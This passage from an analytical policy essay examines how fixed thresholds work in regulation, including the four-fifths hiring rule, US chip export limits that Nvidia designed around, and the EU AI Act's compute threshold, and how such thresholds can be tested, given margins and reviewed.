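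That last extension produces strange results. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 1% of one group and 1.3% of another. The ratio is 1.3, so the detector fails, although the gap is only 3 people in 1,000. A detector that wrongly flags 40% and 49% has a ratio of about 1.23 and passes, although the gap is 90 people in 1,000.

The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which reports the ratio without suggesting a threshold. Watkins and colleagues praise this, but they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80% from IBM's toolkit. Their figure of 600,000 or more total downloads somewhat overstates the problem, because more than half were of Fairlearn. The toolkits that suggest a threshold and have public download figures had about 284,000.

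Courts give the ratio little weight. A claimant must choose a suitable comparison population and usually presents a significance test. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business need, and the case may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Watkins and colleagues conclude that failing the 80% test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A program that picks CVs at random from a large pool would have a ratio near 1 without measuring anything the job requires.

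A developer also loses context by testing one program by itself. Suppose a company uses a CV screener, an automated interview and a written test, each with a ratio of 0.85. All three would pass, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. The 1978 guidelines avoid this problem by applying the rule to the overall process first.

A reasonable defence of a common rule is that it at least gets developers to measure bias. Most developers are not lawyers or statisticians, and the agencies chose four-fifths because it was easy to use. A developer who computes a crude ratio and gets 0.5 has learned something important. I find this argument more persuasive for computing the ratio than for using four-fifths as the pass mark.

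Fairlearn shows that software can report a metric without setting a pass mark, although the data scientist who went looking for one shows how strong the demand is.

### Chips built to fit the export limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China, to limit their use in weapons development, military planning and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence, which the bureau would usually refuse, for any chip that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, as Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) explains.

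These numbers closely fit Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 GB/s. The newer H100 scores about 15,800 and exchanges data at 900 GB/s.

The rule restricted only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to get below just one. It sold China the A800 and H800, which kept the processing performance of the A100 and H100 for AI work but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 GB/s. The slower connection matters mainly when many chips work together. Suppose a training step on H100s spends 100 milliseconds calculating and 20 waiting for data. On H800s the wait would grow to 45 milliseconds, so the step would take about 21% longer. That is inconvenient, but it doesn't prevent anyone from training a leading model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

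In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the 2022 criteria, dropping connection speed and adding performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq, a legal publisher, lists the new thresholds.

| Processing performance | Performance density that brings a chip under control |
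|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

The rule puts the densest and most powerful chips in a stricter category. It also exempts chips below 4,800 that their makers don't design or market for data centres.

The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so removing the connection-speed criterion was enough to cover them. Officials said the density threshold would capture them, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, but that threshold addresses a different workaround, which the bureau described as buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. If a designer split an 800-square-millimetre chip scoring 4,800 into three equal parts, each would score 1,600 with a density of 6, and the rule would cover all three. Chips scoring 1,599 would still escape the rule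 at any density.

Nvidia designed chips to fit the new limits too. Its H20 scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the density limit drops to 1.6, and had a density of about 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit that applied to it. Its RTX 4090 D gaming chip scored about 4,700, just under the limit of 4,800 for chips outside data centres.

The H20 had about 85% less processing performance than the H100, so the 2023 thresholds did substantially limit what Nvidia could sell. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished models. That use became more important as developers turned to models that reason at length. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, then reversed course that summer. In December, President Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The bureau set new thresholds to match that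 decision in January 2026, when it began to consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000 with memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, a range that includes the H200.

Designers can see from any published threshold which feature to change, and they will usually make the change that sacrifices least. Whether the threshold still works depends on whether that change also reduces the danger. Cutting the A800's connection speed barely reduced it, while cutting the H20's processing performance reduced the danger from training models but not from running them. Thresholds on AI metrics have similar weaknesses. An evaluator can lower a model's measured calibration error by changing the bins, and a developer can keep a capable model below a compute threshold by having it learn from a larger one.

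Regulators can't easily avoid this by making rules more complicated. Companies complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate exports to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that only a few experts could understand it, but simplified the calculations. Giving companies longer to prepare can also weaken a rule. The bureau said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment it wanted to restrict.

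### Looking for bunching

Bunching, an excess of cases just below a threshold, is better evidence of people's motives than a single product just below it, which proves little. Economists look for bunching in tax data, where people may keep their reported income just under the level at which a higher rate begins. In surveys of scientific journals, researchers have also found more p-values just below 0.05 than a smooth distribution would predict.

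An analyst could test for bunching at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by counting models in narrow ranges of training compute on a logarithmic scale. The analyst would fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the ranges closest to 10^25, and use it to predict how many models should fall just below and just above the threshold. If developers are limiting compute to stay under the threshold, there should be more models just below it than the curve predicts, and fewer just above.

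Suppose the curve predicts 10 models just below the threshold and the analyst finds 18. Chance alone would produce at least 18 about 1.4% of the time. If the curve predicts 3 and the analyst finds 6, chance alone would produce at least 6 about 8% of the time, so a doubling in such a small group is weak evidence.

An excess can also have innocent causes, such as developers planning training runs around round numbers or a standard number of chips. The analyst should therefore check whether the excess existed before EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and whether similar excesses appear at round numbers with no legal meaning.

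Public data on training runs are too imprecise to show bunching just below 10^25 operations, even if it exists. Given the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Regulators could detect bunching more reliably from the figures that developers report. If those figures bunched just below 10^25 but estimates from hardware records didn't, the most likely explanation would be that developers were using the permitted 30% margin of error to report less compute than they used.

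Designing around a threshold is even harder to detect when the threshold is an evaluation score. Few developers have published a score that triggers a decision, and those that have use different tests, so there is no large set of results to plot around one threshold. A developer might also run a test several times and publish only one result. An outsider would need the full record of attempts to tell whether the developer stopped once it got a convenient score.

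Even with good data, an analyst would miss some products designed around a threshold. The A800's connection speed was a third below the 600 GB/s limit, so a search for chips just under the limit wouldn't have found it.

### Four kinds of harm

Misapplied thresholds waste effort when they flag cases that don't need attention. An employer with 20 applicants from one group may pay for a study of its hiring test because a single hiring decision moved it across the threshold. The people affected usually know and can complain, as the exporters did.

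Dangers that a threshold misses are less visible. The A800 and H800 remained legal to sell to China for about a year after the first rule, and the buyers had no reason to object. In hiring, an applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program made the decision.

False assurance does more harm than just missing a problem, because it changes what people do next. Suppose a company rechecks the CVs its software rejects and finds 30 good candidates a year. If the software then passes the 80% test and the company stops rechecking, it loses 30 candidates a year that it would have found without the test. A label such as "pass" or "fair" is therefore riskier than the ratio it summarises.

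People can also keep using a threshold after its basis is gone. Psychologists still apply fit-index cutoffs from one 1999 simulation to models it never covered. The four-fifths rule may also outlast its basis. The guidelines that contain it were still in the federal code in June 2026, in the version for government contractors, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). But the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

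Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act or change any software. A toolkit that copied the 80% threshold could keep using it to pass and fail models after the issuing agencies had withdrawn it.

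## How can a threshold be set, tested and revised so that it earns trust?

A threshold deserves more trust if someone has measured its errors on models that weren't used to set it. Few thresholds in AI safety seem to have passed such a test. Developers and regulators can also leave a margin for error, allow overrides and commit to a review date, though each has drawbacks.

### Leaving one architecture out

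Suppose researchers have scores for healthy and faulty models from five architecture families. They use four families to set a threshold that flags 5% of healthy models, apply it unchanged to the fifth, and count the errors. They repeat this until they have left out each family once.

The table shows what they would find if scores in the left-out family were higher or lower than in the others. It assumes bell-shaped scores with the same spread everywhere, and faulty models that score, on average, two standard deviations higher than healthy ones.

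| Shift in the left-out family's scores | Healthy models flagged | Faulty models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.4% | 74% |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 2% | 56% |
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 13% | 20% |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 26% | 9% |

A shift of half a standard deviation is easy to overlook in a plot of a few dozen models, but it can more than double the false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous because false alarms almost disappear, so the threshold seems to work better than before while it misses most of the faulty models. Researchers should report the false alarm rate for the worst family as well as the average, which is only 9% across these five rows.

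If the threshold fails the test, the researchers could raise it until no family has more than 5% false alarms. In this example, that would increase the misses in the unshifted family from 36% to 74%. They could instead recompute the threshold for each family, but this requires enough healthy models to estimate what is normal. With ten models, the estimated average is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy models could easily flag 2.5% to 9%.

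The main difficulty in testing a threshold is finding models whose condition is known independently of the metric. For overfitting, researchers can create such models by deliberately training some for too long. But nobody can responsibly build a collection of models that help with biological weapons, so a threshold for that risk probably can't be fully tested.

Testing on only a few families also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If a threshold works in all five families, and those five are a random sample of architectures, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate across architectures is still 45%. Versions of the same base model must stay in the same group, or the threshold's results on the left-out family will look better than they should.

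Researchers can test whether a threshold transfers over time by setting it on last year's models and trying it on this year's. Bae and colleagues' work included a similar small test, in which a prediction for a newer protein model, based on older ones, failed.

### Grading against a reference system

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by comparing each model with a reference system that takes the same test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this in AILuminate, which gives chatbots prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. *AILuminate* describes 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. A set of AI models judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's standard.

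According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference models are open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons combines the two that perform best on the benchmark. The table lists the benchmark's grades and illustrates them with two invented violation rates for the reference.

| Grade | Violating answers compared with the reference | If the reference violates 2% of the time | If the reference violates 1% of the time |
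|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 6% | Over 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference does | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A relative grade cancels out some measurement errors. If a stricter judge doubles every system's violations, the ratios stay the same, and only systems near the fixed limit for Excellent can change grade. A 5% limit on calibration error doesn't cancel out such errors, so changing the bins can change whether a system passes.

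The drawback is that the threshold for each grade changes as the field does. A chatbot that violates the standard 2% of the time is Good in the third column and Fair in the fourth, although its behaviour is the same. A relative grade suits a buyer who wants to compare products, and MLCommons does define Good as competitive "given the present state of the art". It is less useful to someone who needs to know how many harmful answers the chatbot will give.

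AILuminate's standard should mostly get stricter, because better reference models replace worse ones. Company policies could become less strict. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rule.

Ratios of small numbers are also unreliable. If a chatbot and the reference both have a true violation rate of 2%, and each answers 1,000 prompts, the chatbot will get a Fair grade about one time in ten by chance.

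An evaluator can limit the drift by keeping the old reference system and grading new models against both it and the current one. This is easy when the reference models are small and their weights are public. MLCommons also requires anyone who quotes an official grade to give the benchmark's version number and the date they retrieved the result, so readers can tell which standard applied.

### Leaving a safety margin

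An alarm set exactly where danger begins will often come too late, because tests are imprecise and models improve between them. A developer can allow for both:

alarm level = danger level − progress expected before the next test − allowance for error.

Suppose danger begins at a true score of 70%, scores rise by 2 percentage points a month, and the developer tests every six months. Scores are then expected to rise 12 points between tests. The developer also thinks sampling error could be as large as 6 points and uncertainty about elicitation could add 8. If these errors are independent, they are unlikely to be at their worst together, so the developer can combine them as √(6² + 8²) = 10. The alarm level is then 70 − 12 − 10, or 48%. With monthly tests it would be 58%, because scores would be expected to rise only 2 points between tests.

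A threshold has to be adjusted for the full amount of any known bias. If earlier tests understated what models could do by 5 points on average, the threshold should be 5 points lower.

Statistical models can show which part of the error is worth reducing. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use them to estimate how hard each test question is and to separate the sources of variation in a score. Suppose an AI model averages 50% on 50 tasks, and its success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks. With one attempt at each task, the score has a standard error of about 7.1 points. Making ten attempts at each task is easy to run but reduces the error only to 5.8 points, while adding 50 new tasks reduces it to 5.0 and so allows a smaller margin.

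The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the margin must account for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the safeguards. Its examples include capability gains after testing, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and users getting around safeguards. The text gives no formula or minimum size for the margin. METR (2025) also included safety margins in a model framework based on the Code.

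Developers rarely publish figures for their margins. The clearest example is probably Anthropic's first policy, which included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. Developers that sign the Code must explain their margins in reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary, so outsiders may never learn how large the margins are.

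A wide margin makes developers add safeguards early. With an alarm at 48%, a developer would have to protect a model that might still be 22 points below the danger level. The calculation also assumes that the danger level is known, so a margin can't make up for a bad guess about where danger begins.

### Using several indicators, with an override

Several indicators can produce fewer errors than one, depending on how an evaluator combines them. Suppose three independent indicators each flag 10% of healthy models and miss 20% of faulty ones.

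| Rule for flagging a model | Healthy models flagged | Faulty models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator flags it | 10% | 20% |
| Any of the three flags it | 27% | 1% |
| At least two flag it | 3% | 10% |
| All three flag it | 0.1% | 49% |

Flagging a model only when at least two of three indicators flag it reduces both false alarms and misses. Flagging it when any indicator does makes a good filter, because this almost eliminates misses. But these gains depend on the indicators making different mistakes, so three versions of the same measurement are little better than one.

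The AI Act's list of indicators partly has this problem. The Commission uses Annex XIII to decide whether a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations still belongs in the systemic-risk category. The first three criteria in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. Parameter count and data size largely determine compute, so apart from data quality, these three criteria provide only about two independent pieces of information. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. These probably add more, because a developer can improve both after pre-training with relatively little compute.

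The Act gives the Commission wide powers to correct the threshold. It can designate individual models and update the Annex XIII criteria without a new law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*. It must also publish a list of the models in the category. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The recital quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* says the compute threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks of model capabilities.

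The Commission has been slow to use these powers. There seems to be no public record of it designating a model below the threshold. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had given lower priority to work on the designation criteria. The Commission's own research centre, the JRC (2025), had already published six expert reports on how to classify general-purpose models, so the delay doesn't seem to be due to a lack of research.

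The AI Office has moved faster on ordinary enforcement. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules.

An override works better if regulators look for the threshold's mistakes. Each year they could test a random sample of models below the threshold to get direct evidence of the dangerous ones it misses. But a small sample can detect only common failures. If a regulator tests 30 out of 1,000 unflagged models and finds no dangerous ones, there could still be as many as 95 among the 1,000. Regulators would probably find more by concentrating on models whose indicators conflict, such as one with modest training compute and unusually high autonomy, although that sample wouldn't give an unbiased estimate of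 the miss rate.

### The case for a fixed number

The more room officials have for judgement, the harder it is for companies to know what the rules require. A developer that knows a threshold's value in advance can hire evaluators and build safeguards before it needs them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this argument for thresholds in general, on the grounds that protections against biological and cyber risks can take a long time to prepare. It also warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance.

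Fixed thresholds also take little staff time to apply. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when EU enforcement began. If a careful review takes four people three months, the whole unit could complete 36 a year if it did nothing else. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk obligations.

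The best argument for a fixed number is that it is harder to relax under commercial pressure. Suppose a fixed rule misses 10% of dangerous models, while an impartial reviewer who examines each case misses only 5%. If the reviewer gives in to pressure and clears one in 19 of the dangerous models they would otherwise have caught, they also miss 10%. Company policies leave plenty of room for such pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pauses, and don't make clear who has the final say. A numerical threshold makes it much easier to see when a company has broken its promise.

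Companies and governments can still lobby over the threshold itself, as France and Germany did when they pushed for a higher one in the EU. But they have to argue for a change that applies to everyone, which outsiders can notice more easily than a favourable decision about one model.

A fixed number loses this advantage as it gets out of date. If the rule's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% while the impartial reviewer's stays at 5%, the reviewer remains the better choice unless pressure sways them in more than about a quarter of the cases they would otherwise have caught. A sensible compromise is to let officials add a model to the regulated group when they have good evidence of danger, but require stronger, published evidence before they exempt one. The EU's system partly follows this approach by making providers prove that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the regulated group,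 though it doesn't require them to publish their case.

### Review dates and change logs

A regulator can keep most of the benefits of a fixed number by changing it only on known dates, except in emergencies. The Code of Practice takes a similar approach to developers' safety policies. In the Future of Life Institute's text, a developer must assess its policy every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the policy is no longer adequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log explaining what changed and why.

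Developers must update reports on individual models more often, at least every six months for each of their most capable models. There are exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Developers must also revise a report early if new evidence undermines its conclusion, including evidence that a test was less informative than they thought.

The most useful requirement may be that developers list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their argument for a model's safety. A developer could write, for example, that its conclusion depends on the model failing a certain set of hacking tasks, or on nobody finding a way around a particular safeguard. Anyone who can read the report can then check whether this is still true, without waiting for the annual review.

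Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily distinguish reasonable updates from lower standards. Change logs address this problem, and they would be more informative if they also showed how the old and new thresholds classify the same past models. If the new threshold clears four models that the old one flagged and flags none that the old one cleared, readers can see that it is more lenient, though the developer may have good reasons for the change.

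Logs can still leave out important choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers make judgements about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Code already calls for developers to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable, but much of that explanation goes only to the AI Office. A public record would let researchers compare developers, but it could also help someone train a model to pass a particular test.

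How often a threshold needs review depends on how quickly it loses its meaning. The experts who led the drafting suggested updating the Code about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. That may be reasonable for rules about who is responsible for safety inside a company, but it is too slow for a compute threshold, because the compute needed for a given ability falls so quickly. Test scores may need even more frequent review. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that progress is now outpacing the evaluations built to measure it.

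A review date doesn't help much if nothing happens when regulators miss it, because the old threshold stays in force by default, whether or not anyone still thinks it is right. In April, Bertuzzi described the EU's 10^25 threshold as an early test of whether regulators could keep up with the market while keeping the law predictable. Lawmakers could strengthen such reviews by requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for keeping or changing a threshold, and its best estimate of how many models the threshold wrongly flags and how many it misses.
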